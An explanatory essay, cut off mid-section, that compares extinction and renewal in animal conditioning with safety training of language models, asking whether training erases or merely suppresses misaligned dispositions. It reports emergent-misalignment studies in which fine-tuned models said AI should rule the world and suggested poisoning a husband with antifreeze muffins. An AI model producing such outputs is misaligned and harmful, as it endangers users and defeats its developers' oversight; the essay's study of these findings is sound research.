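# Extinction, spontaneous recovery and renewal in animal learning as an analogy for suppressed AI dispositions

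## What extinction is, and why it is compared with safety training

In psychology, extinction is the decline of a learned response when the event the animal learned to expect stops happening. A rat that fears a tone because a shock has always followed it will lose the fear if it hears the tone often enough without a shock. But Ivan Pavlov, the Russian physiologist who founded the study of this kind of learning, reported in 1927 that an extinguished response could reappear after a rest, and psychologists have since found several other ways to bring one back. *Context, Ambiguity, and Unlearning* (Bouton, 2002) described a growing consensus that extinction does not destroy the original learning.

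Some researchers who work on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now describe one of their problems in similar terms. Developers train a model to stop misbehaving, and the misbehaviour disappears from their tests. But whatever produced it may still be in the model, and the misbehaviour may return under conditions that nobody tested. How much these researchers can learn from the animal findings depends on the details of both procedures, so it helps to look at an example of each.

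### A conditioning experiment

*Fear Extinction in Rodents* (Chang, Knapska and colleagues, 2009) describes a standard three-day extinction procedure. On day 1 the experimenter puts each rat in a small chamber with a floor of steel rods. After three minutes a loudspeaker plays a ten-second tone, and during the tone's last second a mild electric shock runs through the floor. The rat gets five such pairings, a little over a minute apart. On day 2 it hears the same tone thirty times without a shock. On day 3 it hears thirty more tones without a shock, which shows how much of the previous day's extinction has lasted.

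A frightened rat freezes, meaning it stops all movement except breathing. A sensor under the chamber registers movement five times a second, and the rat counts as freezing once it has been still for at least a second. Chang and colleagues tell other laboratories to expect very little freezing before the first shock and a great deal by the end of day 1. On day 2, the first tone sets off strong freezing again, but this declines slowly and is close to baseline by the end of the session. On day 3, these rats freeze a little at first, if at all. A control group spends day 2 in the same chamber but hears no tones, and those rats still freeze strongly on day 3. Both groups have had the same time to forget, so the difference must come from hearing the tone without the shock.

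In this experiment, the tone is the cue (the conditioned stimulus) and the shock is the outcome (the unconditioned stimulus). Day 1 is acquisition. "Extinction" refers to both the day 2 procedure and the decline in freezing it produces.

*Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* (Paskewitz, Stoddard and Jones, 2022) defines context as the background stimuli that stay constant throughout a session. Chang and colleagues create two contexts with the same equipment. In the first, the lights and the fans are on, the chamber smells of acetic acid and the rat arrives in a white plastic box. In the second, the only light is red, the fans are off, the smell is ammonia and the box is black. Acquisition takes place in the first context, extinction and the final test in the second.

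Psychologists distinguish four main ways in which an extinguished response can return:

- Spontaneous recovery is its return after time has passed, with no further training.
- Renewal is its return outside the context of extinction; three letters name the contexts of acquisition, extinction and test, so that in ABA renewal the animal goes back to where it first learned, while in ABC and AAB renewal the test takes place somewhere new.
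- Reinstatement is the return of the response to the cue after the animal has met the outcome alone, for instance a single shock with no tone.
- Rapid reacquisition, or savings, is relearning that goes faster than the first learning did.

These effects matter outside the laboratory because exposure therapy, a common treatment for phobias, uses much the same procedure. Patients face what they fear in a safe setting until the fear subsides. Paskewitz and colleagues note that the fear often returns in the following months or outside the clinic.

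The rat in this experiment learns that one event predicts another, and nothing it does affects whether the shock arrives. Psychologists call this Pavlovian conditioning. In operant (or instrumental) conditioning, the animal learns that an action produces a reward, such as a food pellet when it presses a lever. In extinction, pressing the lever no longer produces food. Bouton treats the two kinds of conditioning together because extinguished actions return in the same ways as extinguished reactions to signals, though he adds that most of the research has used signals. This makes the comparison with language models a little awkward, because a model is rewarded for something it wrote, which looks more like pressing a lever than hearing a tone.

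### How a language model learns

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights, which training adjusts. In the first stage of training, pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, and the weights change to reduce its errors. The pretrained model can continue almost any sort of text, including the speech of villains.

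Developers then shape this raw model, in part by fine-tuning it on examples. Each example usually pairs a user's request with the response the developers want, and training makes such responses more likely. Fine-tuning uses far less data than the earlier stage of training. Maarten Buyl, a computer scientist at Ghent University, describes the scales of the two stages as "many orders of magnitude apart" in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025).

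In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) point out in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that a reward carries much less information than an example of an entire response, because it is a single number.

Developers normally leave a model's weights fixed after training, so answering users does not change them. The model can still adapt within a single conversation. If the prompt contains a few worked examples of a made-up rule, the model will often apply the rule to the next case, but this learning lasts only while the examples remain in its context.

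Extinction could therefore have a counterpart in the prompt or in the weights. *Attention as Conditioning* (2025) fits a whole conditioning experiment into a single input. Small transformers (the type of network that underlies most language models) read a series of cues with their outcomes, then the cues alone in a second context, then a test in the first context. With the standard attention mechanism, which can draw on every earlier item in the input, the response to the cue came back strongly at the test because the original pairings were still in the input. When the weights are trained instead, each update changes the same numbers that earlier updates set, so there is no readable record of the original pairings to show whether the old learning survives.

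### Safety training and its test cases

Safety training is later training, by example or by reward, meant to stop a model from misbehaving. A typical example shows the model refusing a dangerous request. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI had access to a version of the company's GPT-4o model that had never had safety training. To make this "helpful-only" version, the developers filtered refusals out of the training examples and then rewarded the model for answering every query.

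Most safety training both withholds a reward and teaches a different response to the same request. The closest animal procedure may be counterconditioning, in which a tone that used to come with shock now comes with food. Bouton reports that fear can return after counterconditioning, as it can after extinction.

Safety training targets misaligned dispositions, which are a model's tendencies to act against the intentions of its developers or users under some range of inputs. A disposition can be present without showing, just as a glass is fragile while it sits on a shelf. Naturally occurring dispositions are therefore hard to study, since researchers don't know in advance what is there or which inputs would reveal it. Researchers instead build a model organism, a model deliberately given a known misaligned disposition, and observe what happens when they try to remove it. The term comes from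 biology, where fruit flies and mice stand in for other animals. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) uses two model organisms, one trained on 2,000 examples and the other on 6,000. After trying to remove the behaviour from each model, the experimenters resume its original training and check whether the behaviour comes back.

AI model organisms, like laboratory rats, are useful because the experimenter knows their history. But a disposition implanted in one short round of fine-tuning may be encoded differently from one that formed gradually over a long period of training.

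The 6,000 examples in that study are now widely used. Jan Betley and colleagues at Truthful AI, a nonprofit research group, compiled them for a paper published in February 2025. Each example pairs a request for Python code with a response that contains a security hole and doesn't flag it. Betley's team fine-tuned GPT-4o and several other models on these examples. GPT-4o then wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. It declared that AI should rule the world, and when a user complained about her husband, it suggested muffins laced with antifreeze. The researchers used the term emergent misalignment for broad misbehaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples.

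The effect varies with the model and the questions. According to Quanta Magazine, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave clearly misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selection of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set, while the original GPT-4o almost never did. The smaller GPT-4o mini showed no such change unless the researchers asked it for code.

Two control conditions narrow down the cause. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that Betley's team did not see the effect after training on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. The effect seems to depend on what the bad code implies about whoever is writing it. However, in *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) later found that GPT-4.1 trained on the educational version does misbehave if the prompt contains cues from that training. Misbehaviour that appears only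 when the prompt resembles the data that produced it is now called conditional misalignment.

Later studies have reproduced the basic result. Wang and colleagues did so with a stricter grader, so their rates are not comparable with the original ones. They got the same kind of misalignment from reinforcement learning that rewarded bad answers, and also found it in the helpful-only version of GPT-4o. Before training on the bad examples, that model misbehaved in only a few narrow areas, which counts against the idea that training on insecure code merely removes safety training and exposes a disposition that was already active underneath. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) repeated the insecure-code training on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two of Alibaba's Qwen models, and alignment scores fell in all four.

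### What a score of zero leaves open

Emergent misalignment is also easy to remove, at least by the usual measure. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes a GPT-4o model that became misaligned after training on insecure code. Fine-tuning it on 120 examples of secure code reduced its measured misalignment to 0%.

That number has two possible explanations. The new training may have removed the basis of the behaviour that the 6,000 bad examples created (erasure), or it may have only blocked the behaviour and left that basis in place (suppression). The speed of the change does not show which happened, because a superficial block can be trained quickly and a shallow disposition can be removed quickly. A rat's behaviour at the end of day 2 is ambiguous in the same way, since the rat sits calmly through the tone in either case.

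Researchers disagree about whether to expect artificial networks to suppress learned behavior without unlearning it, as animals do. *What Neuroscience Can Teach AI About Learning in Continuously Changing Environments* (2025) lists suppression without unlearning among the features of animal learning that are hard to reconcile with how artificial networks train and behave. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) gives grounds for expecting it in artificial networks too. Psychologists have long distinguished between the information a person has stored and what they can retrieve, and simple neural networks in the 1980s already showed savings (faster relearning) when experimenters retrained them on material they had apparently lost.

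In *Sound check, stage design and screen plot*, Wotjak (2018) warns mouse researchers that an animal that does not freeze may still be afraid. In one of his experiments, a burst of noise that he had paired with shock produced less freezing than a pure tone did when the mice were back in the chamber where they had been shocked, probably because the noise made them frantically active instead. He advises researchers to report a decrease in freezing and to be careful about calling it a decrease in fear. The same caution applies to OpenAI's zero, which describes only the model's answers to a particular set of questions.

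The speed at which a behaviour returns under retraining is a more telling measurement. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) measures this in networks that first learned a set of rules and then, through fine-tuning, stopped using some of them. When training on the original material resumed, the networks recovered many of the suppressed rules much faster than an untrained network learned them, but this advantage disappeared if the fine-tuning had gone on long enough. The same network can therefore pass from something like suppression to something like erasure with no change in its outward behaviour. The point at which this change appears also depends on the test. Relearning had already begun to slow down while a simple classifier reading the network's internal activity was still almost perfectly accurate.

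If a language model stops misbehaving after safety training, has the training also removed what caused the misbehaviour, and how could anyone tell?

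## The view that extinction adds inhibition and leaves the first learning intact

Pavlov trained dogs to salivate at the sound of a metronome by always following it with food. When the food no longer came, the dogs stopped salivating. In *Conditioned Reflexes* (1927), he concluded that the dogs' brains were actively holding the response back, which he called inhibition. He reached this conclusion by ruling out the possibilities that extinction had destroyed the nervous connection behind the response or that some part of the animal was tired.

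### Pavlov's argument and spontaneous recovery

One of Pavlov's lecture demonstrations shows why he rejected the hypothesis that extinction destroys the original learning. He sounded the metronome for 30 seconds every two minutes without feeding the dog, until it gave only 3 drops of saliva. Twenty-three minutes later, with no further training, the same sound produced 6 drops, and the dog began to salivate after 5 seconds instead of 13. Extinction was incomplete because the dog never quite stopped salivating. Macmillan's *Extinction and spontaneous recovery of conditioned salivation*, a textbook figure based on Pavlov's data, shows a dog that did stop. It saw meat powder every three minutes, always out of reach, and no longer salivated by the fifth and sixth presentations. After a two-hour rest, the response had partly returned. Pavlov wrote that the destruction hypothesis "cannot possibly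 stand for a moment", since extinguished responses always returned in his laboratory.

Fatigue did not explain extinction either. The salivary glands keep working through a whole session if food keeps coming, so the response does not disappear because the glands are tired. To test whether the nerve centres might be tired instead, Pavlov cited a dog that had learned to expect acid in its mouth after being touched and cooled on the skin at the same time. The cold alone never made this dog salivate, yet presenting it three times without acid abolished the response to the touch. It is hard to see how a nerve centre could tire without having been active.

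The more direct evidence for inhibition came from experiments in Pavlov's laboratory. After extinction, a dog's response to meat powder normally took between half an hour and an hour to return. But if the experimenter put weak acid in the dog's mouth and tested the meat powder about five minutes later, the response was almost completely back, even though acid had played no part in the training. Some of Pavlov's staff could not reproduce this. His colleague Zavadsky found that the timing of the test explained the disagreement. The response was strong 40 seconds after the dog had stopped salivating to the acid and nearly absent after seven minutes. Touches, sounds and a person entering the room had the same short-lived effect, which Pavlov called dis-inhibition. The distraction disturbed the inhibition, and the response returned until the disturbance passed. If extinction had destroyed the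 connection, a distraction would not have briefly restored the response.

Bouton traces the idea from Pavlov through the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski, who wrote about it in 1948, to the learning theorists of the 1980s. He says the opposite idea, that extinction is unlearning, is so natural that it "seems difficult to unlearn".

Experimenters since Pavlov have often found only partial recovery, although he claimed that a well-established response always regains its full strength eventually. In his 2004 review *Spontaneous Recovery*, the American psychologist Robert Rescorla called the evidence on what determines the effect sparse and mixed, and suspected that the effect has more than one source. In one of his own experiments, sixteen rats spent eight days learning that a noise or a light predicted food, then eight days learning the same about the other signal. Both signals then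 went through extinction in a single session, and the rats' responses to the two declined in the same way. Two days later, the rats responded more to the signal they had learned about second. If spontaneous recovery came only from the fading of extinction, responses to the two signals should have recovered equally, because both were extinguished in the same session.

### Renewal in another place

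Spontaneous recovery doesn't show why the passing of time brings the response back. Changes of place are easier to control, and Bouton built much of his case on them. He published the classic ABA experiment with D. A. King in 1983, and Nelson, Sanjuan and colleagues describe it in detail in *Experimental Renewal in Human Participants*. Rats first learned in chamber A that a tone predicted shock. One group then heard the tone without shock in chamber A, another group did so in an equally familiar chamber B, and a third group had no extinction. Fear declined at the same rate in both chambers. The experimenters then tested every rat in chamber A. Rats that had extinction there showed very little fear, but rats that had it in chamber B were very afraid, and on the first test trial they were as afraid as the rats that had no extinction.

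This looks like proof that the first learning had survived, but Nelson and colleagues list three other ways to get the same result:

- Chamber A may itself have become frightening. The tone–shock association could then have weakened in chamber B, as the unlearning view requires, while fear of the chamber made up the difference at the test.
- Chamber B may have become a safety signal. The rat would have had no reason to revise what it knew about the tone, because the chamber already explained why no shock came.
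- The rat may have learned to fear the particular combination of the tone and chamber A, which it never met during extinction.

Bouton and King checked for all three. They found no measurable fear of chamber A itself at the time of the test. The rats also feared the tone just as much when they first heard it in chamber B, though they should have feared it less there if part of the fear depended on chamber A or on the combination of tone and chamber. Bouton and King had also paired a light with shock, and they later presented the light alone in chamber B to all three groups to test whether the chamber had become a safety signal. If it had, rats that had already undergone extinction with the tone there should have lost their fear of the light sooner, but they did not.

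Renewal also occurs with rewarded actions. In a 2002 experiment described by Bouton, Crombag and Shaham let rats press a lever for an intravenous mixture of heroin and cocaine. After ten sessions, the rats had twenty extinction sessions, in which the lever delivered nothing. Some rats had their extinction sessions in a different chamber. When they returned to the original one, they pressed about as often as they had when extinction began, although the lever still delivered no drug.

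In ABC renewal, the animal never returns to the place where it learned the response, so leaving the place of extinction must be enough to bring back some of the response. Bouton and Robert Bolles reported this in 1979, alongside one of the early ABA results. Nelson and colleagues found the same effect in people playing a video game. A coloured sensor signalled an attack in one fictional galaxy and stopped predicting attacks in a second, but players reacted to it again in a third. The second galaxy had not become a safety signal.

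ABC renewal is usually weaker than ABA renewal. In a study that Bouton cites, students afraid of spiders had one session of gradual exposure to a tarantula, in a room or on an outdoor patio. A week later, about 30% of the distress that the session had removed was back in students tested in the other setting, and about 7.5% in those tested in the same one. Wotjak warns that experimenters may miss ABC renewal in mice, because it is difficult to build three chambers that a mouse treats as different. However, ABC renewal does not seem to need long training. *Effects of the amount of acquisition and contextual generalization on the renewal* cites an earlier demonstration with lever pressing in which the rats had only five half-hour sessions of acquisition.

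AAB renewal was the last of the three forms of renewal to gain support. Two earlier experiments in Bouton's laboratory had failed to find it, though neither was a good test. Bouton and Ricker (1994), in *Renewal of extinguished responding in a second context*, then designed three experiments to test for it. In the first, sixteen rats pressed a lever for food in two chambers. In one chamber, the lights went out for a minute and a shock followed, twelve times over three days. The lights then went out 32 times over four days without a shock. The rats spent equal time in the other chamber, where there was no darkness or shock.

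The experimenters measured fear by dividing the number of lever presses during the minute of darkness by the total for that minute and the minute before. A ratio of 0 means that the rat stopped pressing in the dark, and 0.5 means that the darkness made no difference. The average ratio was 0.15 on the last acquisition trial, and by the last extinction trial it did not differ reliably from 0.5. When the experimenters turned off the lights in the other chamber, the rats' pressing slowed again, and significantly more than it did in the chamber where both acquisition and extinction had taken place. Most of the difference appeared on the first test trial.

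The second experiment used food instead of shock. At the end of acquisition, a rat put its head into the food cup about ten times during the tone. By the end of extinction it almost never did, but the response again returned more strongly in the other chamber. In the third experiment, some rats had acquisition and extinction with a separate noise in the second chamber, so both chambers had the same history of shock and its absence. Renewal was about as large in these rats as in the others. Therefore, neither a return to the place of acquisition nor a special fear of the test chamber can explain renewal.

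### Reinstatement, rapid reacquisition and resurgence

Pavlov noticed that giving a dog the food or acid by itself sped up the return of an extinguished response. One presentation was often enough to restore the response if extinction had not gone far. Rescorla and Heth reported the equivalent effect for fear in 1975, and the procedure has changed little since.

In a recent version, Short, Bui and colleagues (2022), in *Sex-dependent effects of chronic exercise on cognitive flexibility but not hippocampal Bdnf*, gave mice six pairings of a tone with a shock. The next day, the mice heard the tone 45 times without a shock in a different-looking chamber. On the third day, half of them received a single one-second shock in this extinction chamber, with no tone, while the others just spent time there. On the fourth day, all of them heard the tone again in that chamber. Among young adult mice,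 those shocked on the third day froze more when they heard it.

Reminded mice of every age also froze more before the first tone sounded. This fits Bouton's argument that the lone shock makes the chamber seem dangerous, and that this expectation of danger revives fear of the tone. Hence, as Bouton (2006) notes in a later review, reinstatement does not occur if the animal receives the shocks in a place unrelated to the test. It also fails if the animal is shocked in the test chamber but then spends long enough there without further shocks. The danger of the chamber cannot fully explain the effect, however, because it does much less to increase fear of a cue that has never undergone extinction, which shows that the extinguished cue is unusually sensitive to its surroundings.

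Rapid reacquisition is the most intuitive sign that the first learning survives extinction, but it is also the hardest to interpret. In 1992 Napier and colleagues taught rabbits to blink at a signal, extinguished the response and then taught it again. The rabbits relearned it significantly faster than rabbits new to the signal learned it, and the design ruled out spontaneous recovery and reinstatement as the explanation. One advantage of this test, according to *Behavioral and immunohistochemical characterization of rapid reconditioning following extinction of contextual fear*, is that researchers can compare the effect of the same training trial before and after extinction. In that paper's experiments, rats quickly relearned to fear a chamber, and neither the number nor the length of the extinction sessions made a difference over the range studied.

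But Bouton reports that after many extinction trials, rats relearn a fear or a taste aversion more slowly than they first learned it. In one of his experiments, relearning was slow even though another test showed that the original learning was still there, so slow relearning is poor evidence that extinction erased the original learning.

Resurgence is one more form of return, and it occurs when an animal has learned a replacement for the old action. *Connecting extinction learning in the laboratory and the wild* (Anselme and Güntürkün, 2026) describes the usual procedure. An animal learns one action for a reward, such as pressing a lever, and the experimenter extinguishes it. The animal then learns a second action, such as pulling a chain. When the chain also stops producing rewards, the animal goes back to pressing the lever, although nothing has suggested that the lever works again. Anselme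 and Güntürkün compare this to ABC renewal, with the rewards for the replacement as the context of extinction, so that the animal enters a new context when those rewards stop.

### Bouton's retrieval account

Bouton explains all of these effects in terms of memory retrieval. After acquisition and extinction, an animal has learned both that the outcome follows the cue and that it does not. Both memories remain, so the cue is ambiguous, as a word can be. Bouton's example is someone shouting "Fire!", which is a warning in a cinema and an order to shoot at a shooting range. The listener knows both meanings, and the surroundings determine which one comes to mind.

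Bouton and Ricker turn this into a simple model. Acquisition forms a link through which the cue activates the animal's representation of the outcome. Extinction leaves this link intact and adds another that inhibits the same representation. The inhibitory link works only when the cue and the extinction context are both present. If the first link has strength E and the inhibitory link has strength I, the response depends on E − I in the extinction context and on E alone everywhere else.

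This account predicts renewal in all three designs, but it also predicts that renewal will be equally strong in each. In fact, ABA renewal is the strongest and AAB renewal is the hardest to detect. Harris and colleagues found in 2000 that the first learning transferred freely between contexts before extinction but depended more on its own context afterwards. This may explain the difference, because some of E would be lost when the animal left the place of acquisition.

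Context matters much more for extinction than for acquisition. Bouton's explanation is that context controls whatever an animal learns second about a cue, which he suggests memory stores as "a conditional, context-specific exception to the rule". When animals learn from the start that a cue signals the absence of an outcome, that learning carries over well to new places, which is evidence against Pavlov's belief that inhibition is fragile in general. Nelson and colleagues report that even a straightforward positive association can become tied to its context if it is learned second, and *Contextual control of first- and second-learned excitation* (2009) cites further evidence from rats that learned conflicting things about a tone.

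Counterconditioning fits the same pattern. If a signal is paired with shocks in one place and later with food in another, a rat that returns to the first place becomes afraid again and stops looking for food. If the food comes first, the food response returns instead. Anselme and Güntürkün describe an alternative explanation, in which a failed prediction makes the animal search its surroundings for a reason, so it pays unusual attention to the context when extinction begins.

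The account extends to spontaneous recovery if the passage of time also changes the context, so that testing an animal a month later is like testing it in a different place. Cody Brooks, working partly with Bouton, tested this idea by presenting a brief extra signal now and then during extinction and again just before the test. If the response returns because the animal fails to retrieve extinction, this reminder should weaken it. The signal reduced both spontaneous recovery and ABA renewal, which suggests that the two have a common cause. In other experiments, a delay combined with a change of place had a larger effect than either alone.

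Recent events can also serve as context, which would explain why relearning is sometimes fast and sometimes slow. During acquisition, pairings of cue and outcome usually follow one another, so the animal may learn to treat a recent pairing as a sign that more are coming. During a long extinction, unpaired trials follow one another in the same way. Ricker and Bouton tested this in 1996 by mixing the two kinds of trial during relearning. Animals responded strongly after a trial with the outcome and weakly after a trial without it.

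Bouton also counts hunger, mood, hormones and drugs as possible contexts. For example, rats that undergo extinction while on a tranquilliser become afraid again when the drug wears off. Gershman, Monfils and colleagues (2017), in *The computational nature of memory modification*, see a weakness in this account because no one has settled what a context consists of or when a new one begins. If a place, an hour, a drug and the last trial all count as contexts, almost any return of the response can be explained after the fact by a change of context. Experiments like those of Brooks are persuasive because they test predictions, made in advance, about what should prevent the return.

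### Lesions and older mice

The common explanation has limits, because brain damage can remove one form of return without the others. Most of this work concerns the hippocampus, a structure that helps animals learn about places. The fornix is a bundle of fibres that connects the hippocampus with other parts of the brain. In earlier experiments that Short and colleagues discuss, cutting the fornix abolished reinstatement in rats but not spontaneous recovery or renewal.

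This makes sense if reinstatement requires the animal to learn that a particular chamber has just become dangerous and then apply that knowledge to the tone, while spontaneous recovery and renewal require only that it fail to retrieve what it learned in extinction. But the result is a problem for treating the forms of return as interchangeable measures of how much of the first learning has survived, because a rat with a cut fornix would appear to have lost its fear on one test and kept it on another.

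Short and colleagues found a similar pattern in healthy ageing. Their 11-month-old mice froze more to the tone than young adults did on the final test, so they had not lost the fear. But a reminder shock made little difference to those in standard housing, perhaps because they were already more fearful and the reminder had less room to increase their freezing. Males that had lived with a running wheel for three months showed reinstatement, but that result comes from only four reminded animals.

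The role of the hippocampus in renewal is less clear. Anselme and Güntürkün cite recordings from rats in which hippocampal activity represented the place and the task together during ABA renewal. These recordings show that the hippocampus carries this information, but not that renewal requires it. The same review describes an artificial neural network that controlled a simulated animal during acquisition in one context and extinction in another. The network showed ABA renewal without being programmed to, but only if it could replay stored experiences during learning. Such replay is one of the functions researchers attribute to the hippocampus.

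### Why return might be useful in the wild

In a laboratory extinction experiment, the experimenter stops the food permanently, so a rat that keeps trying the lever appears to be making a mistake. Anselme and Güntürkün argue that the same behaviour would usually be sensible outdoors, where food that has run out in one place may grow back or turn up elsewhere. In their view, natural selection has never favoured giving up for good, and after a loss animals "try harder, try later again, try differently".

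They match each way an extinguished response can return with a situation that ecologists study. Spontaneous recovery resembles the way bumblebees and hummingbirds revisit flowers they have emptied. These animals remember how long ago they visited and time their next visit to when the nectar has refilled. Reinstatement resembles the way an animal that has given up searching starts again after finding a single seed, since seeds tend to lie in patches. AAB renewal resembles a move to a new feeding ground. For this comparison they use the marginal value theorem, a model of foraging in which an animal should leave a patch once the rate at which it finds food there drops below the average it could expect elsewhere.

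Some of the matches between laboratory effects and behaviour in nature are loose, and the authors admit that evidence for ABA renewal in nature is not so clear. Their example is guppies that fled to deeper water when an artificial bird passed overhead and returned to the surface once it had gone. But a predator is itself dangerous, unlike the wall colour or smell that defines a context in the laboratory. A foraging animal also chooses when to move, and usually leaves while there is still some food. In the nectar example, a bee that has learned how fast a flower refills is acting on a correct prediction, so its return need not involve any suppressed response.

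The proposal predicts strong spontaneous recovery in species that live on renewable food, such as nectar feeders, and less in desert rodents that depend on seeds scattered by the wind. Anselme and Güntürkün say they would give up their framework if a species' ecology made no difference, or if offering animals something else to do did not reduce the return of the old behaviour. Few researchers have made such comparisons so far. If the framework is right, it explains why animals would have evolved to keep what they first learned. Language models have no such evolutionary history, so any similar effect in them would need a different explanation.

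### How much of the first learning survives

When a response returns to an extinguished cue, and the experimenter has ruled out other explanations, such as fear of the test chamber, the animal must have kept some of what it learned in acquisition. If it had lost everything, it would react like an animal that had never met the cue. This seems to hold even after long extinction. Bouton describes rats that had eight pairings of a cue with shock, followed by 84 extinction trials. Their fear was gone after about 20 trials, yet after all 84 it still returned in the original chamber. In another laboratory, rats showed at least as much renewal after 100 extinction trials as after 20.

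The stronger claim is that the first learning survives intact. The best support for it comes from cases where the response returns completely, as in Bouton and King's experiment, where rats became as afraid again as rats that had never undergone extinction. Rescorla even suggested that the original learning may be perfectly preserved. But a rat that has stopped pressing the lever altogether cannot show any more fear, so a weakened association and an intact one may look the same. Partial return is also ambiguous, because some of the association may have been lost, or the animal may still be retrieving some of its extinction learning. The 30% of distress that came back in the spider study fits either explanation.

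Bouton points out that extinction of fear, like its acquisition, needs a type of receptor in the amygdala that is involved in strengthening connections between nerve cells. He takes this as a sign of new learning. It shows that extinction is an active process, but weakening an old connection could also be an active process, so this evidence from the brain does not establish whether extinction leaves the first learning intact.

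The return of a response also does not show that the kind of inhibition Pavlov and Bouton propose had been holding it back. Paskewitz and colleagues reproduced the main forms of return with revised versions of the Rescorla-Wagner model, whose original form treats extinction as unlearning. Gershman and colleagues reproduced them by assuming that animals attribute acquisition and extinction to different hidden causes.

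A response's failure to return proves even less. In Bouton's laboratory, the response on the first test trial after a delay was sometimes as strong as at the end of acquisition, but it had usually dropped by the second trial. Bouton and Ricker suggest that the first unrewarded trial reminds the animal of extinction. An experimenter who averages over a long test can therefore miss a response that returned at full strength and disappeared within a minute. Pavlov also reported that if he kept presenting the metronome after a dog had stopped salivating, nothing visible changed, but the response took longer to come back. He called this "silent extinction beyond the zero". So extinction may have gone much further in one dog than in another even when neither salivates, and a test after an hour could find the response in only one of them, even though both would eventually recover it.

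## The views that extinction partly erases, or depends on what the animal infers

Bouton's account is verbal and does not predict how strongly an extinguished response should return. The best-known mathematical theory of conditioning, which Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972, does predict this. Psychologists often describe it as the theory that extinction is unlearning, which is true if the animal learns only about the cue. If the animal also learns about the place, the theory predicts that extinction will erase only part of the learning and that the response will return when the animal moves to a different place.

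### The Rescorla-Wagner rule

In this theory, animals learn only when something surprises them. After each trial, the strength of every signal that was present changes by the amount

ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

Here V is the strength of the association between one signal and the outcome, and ΔV is the change in it. ΣV is the total strength of all the signals present on that trial, which represents how strongly the animal expects the outcome and therefore how strongly it responds. λ is the total strength that the outcome can support, usually 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 if it does not. The difference λ − ΣV is the animal's surprise, or prediction error. α is how noticeable the signal is and β is how quickly animals learn about this outcome, and both lie between 0 and 1. V can fall below zero, in which case the signal is an inhibitor and makes the animal expect the outcome less.

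Suppose the only signal is a tone and αβ is 0.3. Each time a shock follows the tone, V moves 30% of the way towards 1. When the shocks stop, λ is 0 and ΣV is just V, so each trial removes 30% of what is left. V falls from 1 to 0.7, then to 0.49, and after ten trials it is below 0.03. V is the rule's only record of what the animal learned about the tone, so a fully extinguished tone is no different from one the animal has never heard. Gershman and colleagues call this prediction the main weakness of the theory, since extinguished responses do return.

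Paskewitz and colleagues think this criticism is based on a mistake. In their original paper, Rescorla and Wagner treated the context as a signal, but later readers often left it out.

### Renewal with half of the learning erased

A rat might learn to fear a tone in chamber A and then undergo extinction in chamber B. If the tone and the chambers are equally noticeable, the associative strengths of the tone and the chamber the rat is in change by the same amount on each trial, because the same prediction error determines both changes.

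During acquisition, the tone and chamber A gain strength together until the total is 1, with 0.5 each. When extinction begins, the tone still has 0.5 and chamber B has 0. No shock comes, so the total of 0.5 is too high, and both strengths fall in equal steps until each has lost 0.25 and the total is 0.

| | Tone | Chamber A | Chamber B |
|---|---|---|---|
| After acquisition in A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
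| After extinction in B | 0.25 | 0.5 | −0.25 |

In chamber B the rat no longer responds, because the tone's 0.25 and the chamber's −0.25 cancel out. Back in chamber A, the response is 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75. In a place the rat has never visited, it is 0.25. The rule therefore produces ABA renewal and a weaker ABC renewal, as experimenters have found, even though extinction has erased half of the tone's strength. The response in chamber A is a poor measure of how much the rat still knows about the tone, because two thirds of that response comes from the chamber.

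The example also shows why extra extinction trials may achieve nothing. Once the total is 0, the missing shock no longer surprises the rat, and the strengths stop changing. Because chamber B's negative strength brings the total to 0, the tone keeps some of its positive strength. Bouton's rats, whose fear returned after 84 extinction trials, may therefore have lost part of their first learning early on and kept the rest because the later trials produced no prediction error.

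### Where the rule fails

The simple version of the rule does not predict AAB renewal. If extinction also takes place in chamber A, the values of the tone and the chamber both fall from 0.5 to 0, so no fear should return when the tone is played elsewhere. But Bouton and Ricker found that fear did return. The example also implies that moving the rat to chamber B before extinction should halve its fear, whereas Bouton and King's rats feared the tone as much in B as in A.

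Both problems become smaller if the calculation includes the time between trials. A rat spends most of each session in the chamber with no tone or shock, which reduces the chamber's strength during acquisition and leaves more for the tone. Suppose that the tone ends acquisition with 0.8 and chamber A with 0.2. Extinction in chamber B then takes 0.4 each from the tone and chamber B, so the later response is 0.6 in chamber A (ABA) and 0.4 in a new place (ABC). Extinction in chamber A takes 0.5 each from the tone and chamber A, so the response in a new place is 0.3 (AAB). Renewal is therefore strongest in ABA and weakest in AAB, as experimenters have observed. When Paskewitz and colleagues simulated whole sessions, with gaps before the trials, they also got weaker renewal in the AAB design, though the difference was small.

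Spontaneous recovery is harder for the rule to explain, because the rule changes only the associations of signals that are present. A rat's associations therefore don't change while it sits in its home cage for two weeks, and the rule predicts the same response at the test as at the end of extinction.

Rapid reacquisition in the extinction context is also unexplained. The total strength of the tone and the chamber there is 0, as it would be for a new tone in a new chamber, so relearning should take as long as first learning, but Napier's rabbits relearned faster.

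The rule also implies that the extinction chamber becomes a general safety signal that reduces fear of any cue. Bouton and King looked for this effect with a light and did not find it, nor did Nelson in video game experiments. Paskewitz and colleagues cite a later experiment that did. They suggest the results depend partly on how familiar the place was, because animals learn more slowly about things they have encountered many times.

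Another experiment they describe is harder to reconcile with a general safety signal. The animals underwent extinction with one cue in one chamber and a second cue in another. Some then met each cue in the chamber where the other had been extinguished, and they were more afraid than animals that met each cue in the chamber where it had been extinguished. Both chambers should have been equally good safety signals, so the animals must have learned something about the combinations of cue and chamber.

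### Letting inhibition fade

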